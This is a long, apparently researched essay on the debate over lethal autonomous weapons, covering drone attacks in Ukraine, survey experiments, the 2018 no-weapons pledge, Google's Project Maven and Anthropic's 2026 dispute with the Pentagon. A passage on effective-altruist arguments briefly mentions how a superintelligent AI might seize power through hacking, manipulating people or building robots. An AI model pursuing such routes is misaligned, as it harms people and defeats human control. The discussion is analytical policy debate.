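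Defences are harder to judge. Chicken wire that protects a window can't protect a crowd in the street. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the threat was real and people's ability to defend themselves limited. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that swarms could kill very many people, since the drones would soon run out of energy.

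Scharre and Russell agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre wrote that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell told the Lords that the software would inevitably spread, so a ban should apply to the physical weapons. He said a group like Isis could convert some civilian drones, but he did not think it could have set up a factory to make millions. He added that human pilots would do better at a small scale.

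So both expected homemade weapons to remain a limited threat. The value of a treaty against swarms then depends mainly on whether armies would otherwise buy millions of small autonomous weapons, which other people could then buy or steal. If they would, a treaty might prevent the massacres in the film.

Scharre published his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS), in February 2018. He opened by thanking the four for a thoughtful, point-by-point reply. He wrote that people who agreed about what was technically feasible could still disagree about "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology".

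Scharre (2018) also described two recent attacks, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted that armed groups would launch more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and would eventually use swarms. But he thought they were unlikely ever to have enough drones, or good enough ones, for anyone to reasonably call them weapons of mass destruction.

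### Autonomous weapons since the film

The Russian ambassador was wrong about the date. In July 2026, less than nine years after he spoke, a Russian drone with an autonomous AI system killed three Ukrainians. Ruberry (2026), summarising a New York Times report in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found the drone's computer, a small Nvidia model, in the wreckage along with unencrypted object-recognition software. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers supply it there.

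Ukraine may have used autonomous drones earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Piloted drones later showed that they had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons.

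An even earlier case, from Libya in 2020, is disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu drones hunting down retreating fighters there. In 2022 Russell treated this as an established autonomous attack, but Weber notes that no one has confirmed it. When Russell raised the Kargu in Geneva in 2023, the Turkish ambassador said nobody had ever claimed that it was autonomous, but Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements, which offered autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition.

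These cases show that Russell was right about the technology, which Scharre had never disputed. They support the film's predictions about scale less well. An attack in which ten drones kill a couple of soldiers is not mass destruction, and the reported users have been armies and the sides in a civil war, not terrorists attacking a parliament. Scharre's prediction has so far held up better on this point.

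The evidence on mass production partly supports both. Armies now buy small, cheap drones in enormous quantities, and drone strikes cause about 80 per cent of casualties in Ukraine, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. But people still steer most of these drones, and AI usually takes over only for the last part of the attack. Choussat says this is because only a human can reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy on a battlefield.

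Scharre was also right that people would find defences. Ukrainians have hung nets over miles of road, and about three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. Drones have still been decisive in the war, because they are so cheap that an army can afford to lose most of them. Autonomy will weaken some defences. Jamming, for example, cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone does not need that link.

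The war in Ukraine is an imperfect test of the film's scenario, however. Choussat argues that killing civilians indiscriminately is technically easier than fighting an army, because the attacker does not care whom the drones hit. He concludes that most countries have lacked a motive to build weapons for this purpose. If he is right, the absence of massacres so far is due more to governments' intentions than to technical limits, and a rogue state might have different intentions.

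Scharre does see risks in autonomous weapons. He objected to the film's scenario, a massacre by terrorists, and has worried more about what armies might do to each other. In a later interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he warned that competition might push armies to remove humans from decisions, which could lead to "flash wars" that escalate too fast for anyone to stop.

### Survey experiments on names and films

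Campaigners and their critics both assumed that phrases like "killer robots" affected public opinion. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the sample read about robotic "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about a campaign to ban either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots".

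The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and most supported a campaign for a ban. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. But the result counts against the claim that the Campaign had frightened people into opposition with a scary name.

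Kevin Young and Carpenter examined science fiction more closely in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, to bring killer robots to mind, and half were asked afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

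Young and Carpenter found that people who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, especially if the questions about films came first. The order of the questions was random, but the researchers could not randomize how much science fiction people had watched. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons.

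When the survey asked opponents to explain their view, most gave moral reasons. They thought humans should make such judgements and answer for mistakes, or they feared that tyrants would use the machines. Few mentioned science fiction. This is good news for the Campaign, but the results probably all come from the same 2013 survey, so they don't independently confirm one another.

None of this research tests Russell's main worry, that Terminator pictures made people think the weapons were imaginary. Carpenter and Young measured opposition to the weapons but not how urgent people thought the problem was, and someone can strongly oppose a weapon they think is imaginary while seeing no need to do anything about it. Both also surveyed the public, although officials were the people who most needed convincing.

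Michael Horowitz published *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* in 2016, a year before his comparison with the landmine campaign. In two survey experiments, he varied the circumstances in which the United States might develop or use autonomous weapons. Americans were more willing to support developing them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to support using them if this would protect American troops.

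This result is awkward for FLI because both its 2015 letter and *Slaughterbots* warned that dangerous people would acquire autonomous weapons. The warning is meant to build support for a treaty, but Horowitz's experiments suggest that it may also make people want their own country to have the weapons first. Advocates who use this warning need to explain why a treaty would protect people better than an arsenal.

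### Whether stigma backfired

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, blame the Campaign's lack of success partly on its strong language and on science fiction. They call the problem "over-securitization". In international relations scholarship, "securitization" means presenting an issue as an urgent threat, and they think the Campaign did this too much.

Solovyeva and Hynek argue that stigma worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers because people could easily understand these weapons. Autonomous weapons are much more complicated. Campaigners had to distort them to make them seem simple and frightening, and popular culture made the distortion worse. The Campaign attracted many supporters and made people feel less secure, but it also made its case easier for opponents to dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a debate led by experts, with a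 less ambitious agreement that more governments could accept.

Some evidence supports this. The Russian ambassador called the weapons science fiction, and officials who talked about the "Skynet thing" in effect did the same. The history of blinding lasers arguably supports Solovyeva and Hynek's advice better than they realise, since the Red Cross relied on expert meetings and private persuasion.

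However, the Terminator comparisons began before the Campaign, and Carpenter's survey found that the name "killer robots" did not change public opinion. Solovyeva and Hynek report no substantial change in the Campaign's message over its first decade, although it had shifted towards human dignity by 2021. The ambassador's outburst was a response to *Slaughterbots*, which has no Terminators in it, so a government can apparently dismiss a weapon as fiction whatever it looks like.

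Government support for a treaty grew between 2020 and 2026 even though Stop Killer Robots kept "killer robots" in its name, which suggests that stigma did not backfire with governments in general.

Solovyeva and Hynek could reply that the military powers matter most and remain opposed. The United States does object to stigma. Duncan reports in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that an American official at the 2026 UN talks warned against a standard that "stigmatizes innovation". But American officials also repeated that AI could make force more precise, and said that human judgement in war is often flawed. They object to the stigma because they want the weapons, so a milder campaign would have left them with the same reason to refuse.

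Governments have also tried something close to the alternative in the CCW's long expert discussions, which have not produced any binding rules. Strong language may have given opponents an excuse, but the evidence that it kept the Campaign from winning a treaty is weak.

### The British definition

A futuristic picture of autonomous weapons can also help a government that takes the subject seriously. In 2013 the British Ministry of Defence said it had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". At the CCW in 2021, Britain opposed creating or using systems without meaningful human involvement, but it also opposed a treaty to ban them.

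Russell told the Lords committee that he found this hard to understand. If autonomous weapons could decide a war, he said, it was "military suicide" for Britain to give them up while insisting that its enemies be free to have them. The only explanation he could find was the British definition of autonomy, which requires a machine to be able to grasp "higher-level intent", roughly the purpose behind an order. Under that definition, a weapon that follows an identifiable set of rules is merely "automated", even if it finds and kills people without human help.

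Britain was reluctant to ban autonomous weapons. At the 2015 talks, it argued that they "do not and may never" exist, according to CNAS (2015). When AI researchers asked the government to consider a ban in 2016, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied that fully autonomous systems were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all", and that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define". Russell concluded that Britain had denied itself nothing "except for weapons that may never exist".

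The definition also causes trouble in negotiations. Diplomats can usually start with a broad category and then specify which weapons in it to ban. But if the category contains only machines with something like human understanding, it is empty, and adding conditions cannot bring today's drones into it. The American and UN definitions are similar and do not require such understanding.

British officials may have chosen their definition for honest reasons. A machine that follows fixed rules is different from one whose behaviour nobody can predict, and Solovyeva and Hynek draw a similar line when they exclude the Israeli Harpy because it follows a "script". Russell himself said he had always found Britain to be acting in good faith. The government also argued that a treaty was unnecessary because the law of war already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it, and this argument does not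 depend on any definition of autonomy.

Whatever its purpose, the British definition of autonomous weapons let the country renounce machines like the Terminator and keep almost everything else. The drones in *Slaughterbots* recognise a face, fly to it and fire, all according to criteria that someone programmed in advance, so under this definition they would arguably not be autonomous weapons.

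## The 2018 pledge and refusals by AI companies

Britain gave up almost nothing when it renounced autonomous weapons. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought a more demanding promise from the people who would have to build them. If enough engineers and companies refused the work, armies might have to do without the weapons, whatever diplomats decided in Geneva.

### What the signers promised

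At the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signers agree that no machine should ever decide to kill a person, because it would make choices for which other people, or nobody, would be to blame. They also make the practical argument that the weapons could become powerful instruments of oppression, especially when combined with surveillance data, because they would make killing easier, safer for the killer and harder to trace.

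The signers then call on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws. Since these do not yet exist, the signers promise not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons.

DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that the people involved had never before promised individually not to develop autonomous weapons. Signatories of the 2015 letter had asked governments to act without promising anything themselves. Russell had said that someone could consistently sign that letter and still work on AI weapons, which the pledge ruled out.

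Campaigners' requests to governments depended on governments acting, and in Geneva a single state could block action. The 2018 pledge took effect as soon as someone signed it, and no state could veto it. But it bound only its signers, whereas a law also binds people who disagree with it. It also had no inspectors or penalties, so a signer who broke it would suffer only some damage to their reputation. The pledge was meant to serve until there was a law, and according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), the signers hoped their example would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement.

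Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July at a large AI conference in Stockholm. The Future of Life Institute counted signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90. By the end of the month, over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed. The total had reached 5,218 by April 2026, far below the 34,378 signatures on the 2015 letter. People may be more willing to ask something of governments than to promise something themselves, though the letter also had much more publicity.

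Musk, Russell, Bengio, Walsh and Demis Hassabis signed the pledge. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its parent company, Google, did not, but Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, signed as an individual. Many of the other organisations, such as University College London and the Swedish AI Society, were unlikely to be asked to build autonomous weapons. The pledge meant more from Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer with military customers, which had made a similar promise on its own in 2014.

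### The boycott of KAIST

Three months before the pledge, researchers had obtained a promise from a university by threatening to stop working with it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology, opened a centre for military AI research with the arms company Hanwha Systems. On 4 April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

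KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied the same day that the university did not intend to develop such weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity. The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

The threat worked quickly because KAIST needed foreign colleagues for joint projects and for its reputation, and it could not easily replace boycotters such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The boycotters were also asking for very little. KAIST kept the centre open, and Shin maintained that it had never planned to build the weapons. KAIST made a public commitment, while Hanwha, which did not need professors' goodwill, made none. There is no good evidence that the boycott changed anyone's research.

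### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees won more that spring by protesting against Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage using AI. Human analysts and commanders still chose what to attack, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but many employees thought it would help the military kill people. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Google's contract for the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

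In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Project Maven contract with the Pentagon when the contract expired the following year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then published AI principles that listed technologies Google would not build, including weapons and others mainly intended to injure people. He also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, so the employees did not get everything they wanted.

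The employees had power over Google because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But Google had much less power over the Pentagon. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew from a video-sorting tool into a system that armed forces use to plan and direct operations.

The commitment on weapons lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google replaced its entire list of things it would not build with general promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Google had also become tougher with protesters, dismissing about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

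The 2018 pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so removing the list did not break it. But Hassabis had signed the pledge, and it has no procedure for asking signers whether they still stand by it. A company can also repeal its own rules without anyone else's agreement.

Five months later the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

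### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

One of these companies, Anthropic, soon refused part of the work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

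Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written restrictions and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not object to military work or, in principle, to autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to help the department make it more reliable. Signatories of the 2018 pledge could not have made that offer without breaking their promise to take no part in developing the weapons.

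Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons resembles the toy gun argument that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began with, in that both depend on the technology being unreliable. It is a good reason to refuse now, but it will no longer apply if the models become reliable. Amodei presumably accepts this, but anyone who opposes the weapons on moral grounds should not rely on Anthropic to keep refusing.

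The department argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception.

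This concern is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier to respond. But the fear of sabotage had little support in the California case. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

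On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

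Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei, who runs a competing company, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

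The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, though the judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply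 chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

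The military did not wait for the courts before switching suppliers. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven had moved months earlier, so the project had continued after the departure of both Google and Anthropic. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is no sign that the department gave up any major project because it lacked a supplier.

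### When a refusal works

A company's refusal prevents a weapon only if the customer cannot get what it needs from another supplier. If four companies can do a job and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, the chance that all four will refuse is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). With ten companies, it falls to about 11 per cent.

Real companies also watch one another. If three have refused, the fourth can expect the whole contract, so it has more reason to accept. Punishment also makes refusal harder. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Public support could encourage others to refuse, but in 2026 the Pentagon secured OpenAI's agreement almost immediately.

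Only a few companies can build the best general-purpose models, which armed forces want for intelligence and planning, but many more can build a drone that recognises a person. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including Iran, Turkey and Estonia. Most of the developers are arms manufacturers or the armed forces themselves.

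They also point out that many such systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, whose creators often do not know about the military use. A researcher who keeps the 2018 pledge can still contribute to a weapon by publishing a method that others use in it. Sellers have a similar problem. The Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026 contained an Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia. Refusals by leading AI companies would therefore do least to prevent attacks by cheap swarms, which were Russell's greatest fear.

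Even a unanimous refusal might fail, because a government can compel a supplier it cannot replace. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, perhaps because he had other suppliers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, he would have had more reason to use it. Companies in authoritarian countries can expect even less choice. A refusal will therefore hold only if the courts or the legislature protect the right to refuse, or if the government decides that forcing a company is not worth the trouble.

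A refusal can still gain time. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, and Google kept its rule against weapons for almost seven years. The time would have been valuable if governments had used it to agree on a treaty, as the signers of the 2018 pledge hoped. The next refusal may gain less time. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that his first aim was now to have several.

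Some researchers now want their colleagues to become more involved with the military. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that regulators need AI experts who understand how the weapons fail, and that such experts are largely absent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that defence contractors have already formed partnerships with prominent AI companies. They ask researchers to help develop ways of verifying arms control agreements. Researchers could do this and still refuse to build weapons, but those who refuse all contact with the military lose the chance to influence it, and others may build the weapons anyway.

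### Later promises by AI companies

FLI's own later appeals have the clearest connection to the pledge. In 2023 it again appealed to the people who build AI, asking them to pause work on the most powerful systems. It had probably learned something from 2018, since the method was similar. However, the 2023 letter was a request that anyone could sign, and signers made no promise about their own work. FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, but it also contains no promise by its signers not to build the technology.

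In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Google employees had protested against Maven eight years earlier, and some of the people behind the brief must have known about it. The earlier protest plausibly influenced them, but the court's list of filings does not show that they used it as a model. They also had less effect on their employers than the Maven protesters had on Google, at least at OpenAI, which continued to supply the Pentagon.

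The promises that governments have arranged with AI companies resemble the 2018 pledge but are not known to derive from it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is a conditional refusal, but the companies did not present it as a successor to the campaign against autonomous weapons. There is also no evidence that the campaign inspired the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

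A promise not to build dangerous AI is also harder to keep than a promise not to sell weapons. Anthropic could turn down one customer and keep most of its business, but a company that promises not to build superintelligence has to give up something it may badly want for itself while its competitors go ahead. As with a treaty, a single developer that did not make the promise could endanger everyone.

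## The dispute over whether a weapons treaty would prepare for an AI treaty

Between 2017 and 2022, people worried about existential risk argued over whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would make a treaty on advanced AI more likely. A company could more easily keep a promise not to build dangerous AI if a treaty bound its competitors too. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI takeover, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is named for a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. FLI's public letters on weapons had left out superintelligence, but these writers judged the weapons campaign partly by what it would do about superintelligence.

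### Freitas-Groff and Bogosian in 2017

In August 2017 more than 100 company founders warned the CCW about autonomous weapons. Zach Freitas-Groff responded the same day in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* He had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was one of the world's most pressing problems. He thought it very important to keep lethal weapons away from an AI smarter than humans, because such an AI would be dangerous. He felt "a knot in my stomach" at the thought that the UN might reject a ban and adopt something too weak, and he wondered whether a grassroots movement could put pressure on governments.

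One reader replied that a public movement might antagonise AI researchers and that the dangers of AGI are hard to explain. The reader also said that the field was young, so more research might settle many questions. Freitas-Groff found this last point plausible. He suggested supporting groups like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which worked on a less uncertain problem, and perhaps waiting before building a mass movement about AGI. But he doubted that angering some researchers would do more harm than public pressure would do good.

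His fear about the UN came true nine years later. The law professor Andreas Ziegler's site reported on the November 2026 conference under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is less clear whether a larger movement would have helped. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2022 that she still hoped public pressure might succeed where more years of debate would not. Most governments have since come to support a treaty, but the campaigners have had little success with Russia and the United States, which blocked it.

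Kyle Bogosian thought effective altruists should not help the effort to ban autonomous weapons at all, and in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum he called such a ban a "foolhardy dream". He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army, though he said he held his opinions before he began it.

One of his arguments about AI risk was that a superintelligent system would have many ways to seize power, such as hacking, manipulating people or building its own robots, so taking autonomous weapons away from it would hardly matter. This is convincing if the system is vastly more capable than people, but a system only somewhat more capable might find an existing robot army very useful.

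Bogosian also doubted that a ban would slow the race to build advanced AI, because universities and technology companies did the best research and armies were only trying to adopt it. If armies came to need autonomous weapons, he expected activism to fail, because arms control seems to work only for weapons that are not vital to national security. Events have supported him on both points. Companies still build the leading models and sell them to armies, and the governments that most want autonomous weapons have refused to give them up.

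He was less successful in predicting how armies would treat safety. He expected them to demand more safety and reliability from lethal machines than anyone else would from AI, so researchers could develop good standards for weapons and apply them elsewhere. But in the dispute of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic said current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted the company's restrictions removed. The department may still test its weapons carefully, but it was not offering its practices as a model for civilian AI.

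The commenters Geoffrey Miller and Lee Sharkey worried that rulers could crush dissent with machines that never refuse an order, a problem Bogosian had barely considered. Another commenter, apparently Freitas-Groff, cited the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that peaceful movements often succeed by persuading members of the regime to defect, which robots would not do. He also said that replies like Bogosian's had moved him "somewhat away from my original position".

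Bogosian at first thought this danger too speculative to plan around, but two years later he had changed his mind. In *On AI weapons*, Bogosian (2019) concluded that critics should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He still thought autonomous weapons would probably do more good than harm.

### Aguirre's case for a "dry-run"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, had the impression that many effective altruists did not think autonomous weapons mattered much. In November 2020 he replied on both sites with *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020). He gave three reasons for concern: small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons of all kinds could make a major war more likely, and governing them would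 be "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI".

He set out the third reason under the heading *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, where he listed seven parallels:

- A race to develop the technology is natural and dangerous in both cases.
- Armies may become involved in AGI and certainly will in autonomous weapons.
- National governments are likely to become involved in AGI and certain to in autonomous weapons.
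- Developers of both are likely to keep secrets, and some information about both may be dangerous to share.
- Both raise serious questions about ethics and responsibility.
- Unpredictability and loss of control are key problems in both.
- Early versions may be dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

The parallel about loss of control differs from what FLI had told other audiences. In 2018 Aguirre and three colleagues told people who found superintelligence absurd that the "Skynet" risk was completely unconnected to the misuse of autonomous weapons. In 2020 he told readers who feared a takeover that the weapons raised a problem that "corresponds closely to the control problem in AI in general". The statements are compatible, because the first was about misuse and the second was about machines behaving in ways nobody had predicted.

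Aguirre's example of lost control was a clash between two sides' autonomous weapons. An army wants its weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so each side has a reason to make its weapons less predictable. The weapons may also react to each other too fast for humans to step in. Aguirre suggested that AI safety researchers should study whether a system can be both predictable to its owner and hard for an enemy to exploit.

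One LessWrong commenter answered that people trying to make AGI safe should not expect to be working against an enemy "unless things are already far past having been lost". The cases do differ, since two swarms may become uncontrollable because each side is trying to outwit the other, whereas a misaligned AI could become uncontrollable with no enemy involved. Still, if several countries or companies race to build AGI, they may end up in something like the situation Aguirre describes.

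Aguirre argued mainly that addressing autonomous weapons would force governments to practise cooperating on military AI. Preventing a race to AGI would require such cooperation among rival military powers, and he did not expect the necessary methods and institutions to appear quickly. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had begun to work on AI, deliberately left out military questions so that members could agree more easily.

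Aguirre also thought that autonomous weapons were a good place to start, because so few people wanted them. When AI researchers voted on principles drawn up at Asilomar in California, the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons had the most support. The public disliked the weapons, and few companies yet made money from the kinds that a treaty might ban. He concluded that they offered the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to agree on something.

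A failed attempt at a weapons treaty can still be useful as a dry run, because the participants find out what went wrong. But it is no use as a precedent, and it may even show governments how easily they can block the next treaty.

Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons, argued entirely from precedent when she introduced the institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*. She said that if the world could not agree that AI should not kill people based on sensor data, "we are completely toast" in the pursuit of a positive future. Her precedents were biology, which she thought had kept public trust because governments banned biological weapons early, and nuclear power, which had suffered from its association with the bomb.

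There is still no such agreement, yet FLI has kept campaigning for other limits on AI, so it evidently does not believe that everything depended on this one. Javorsky also wanted to recruit her listeners and may have exaggerated.

In the comments, Bogosian told Aguirre he doubted that anyone had learned much from the landmine treaty that would help with AGI. Aguirre replied that landmines were the wrong comparison and that the convention against biological weapons was a better one. He said people had learned something from that convention about governing dangerous technology, but did not say what.

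Bogosian also thought that a ban was the wrong thing to practise, because he wanted to prepare for developing AGI safely. Aguirre answered that the purpose was to decide together which decisions people may hand over to machines, and that armies could still practise on non-lethal systems and defences. In 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A precedent for banning a kind of AI would therefore be more useful to FLI now than it seemed in 2020, and Bogosian would presumably consider it more harmful.

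Bogosian and Aguirre disagreed most clearly about whether autonomous weapons were an easy case for a treaty. Bogosian expected arms companies and national security concerns to become powerful obstacles, and suggested that governments could agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connections. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cared about a treaty on internet connections, and that an agreement would prove something only if armies had a stake in it. Bogosian conceded that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy area at the time, but predicted that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

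Bogosian was right about this. Armies in Ukraine have since shown how useful drones are, the Pentagon has signed large contracts with AI companies, and the military powers have not agreed to the treaty that Aguirre thought would be an easy win. His mistake is understandable, since few people defended the weapons in 2020 and he could not see how many would want them in a war.

Aguirre's essay is better evidence of influence than most, because he wrote it before the later campaigns began and said in it what he hoped people would learn from the weapons campaign. It is weaker evidence of why FLI began campaigning against autonomous weapons in 2015, because he was writing five years later for people who cared mostly about existential risk, which gave him a reason to emphasise that side of the work.

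He used the same reasoning again in a later comment about FLI's 2023 letter, saying that the call for a pause was a response to an "out-of-control race" to build larger AI systems, not to any particular capability. The first parallel he had given between weapons and AGI was a race, though he could also have taken the idea from older writing about AGI.

### The numbers on war

Autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, and opponents have to weigh this against the harm the weapons may do. In his 2019 post, Bogosian estimated that about half of the people killed in a typical war are civilians. If machines replaced all the soldiers, each war would kill half as many people, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. If three-quarters of the dead were civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. He thought both increases unlikely.

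Aguirre's comparison in 2020 included something that Bogosian's had left out, the small chance that a war becomes a nuclear one. Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a chance p of turning into a nuclear war that kills M people. With machines in place of the soldiers, nobody dies in the first stage, but the chance of nuclear war becomes q. The expected deaths are:

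- With human soldiers: N + pM
- With machines: qM

Machines therefore change the expected number of deaths by (q − p)M − N, where q − p is the rise in the chance of nuclear war. They do more harm than good if that rise is greater than N/M.

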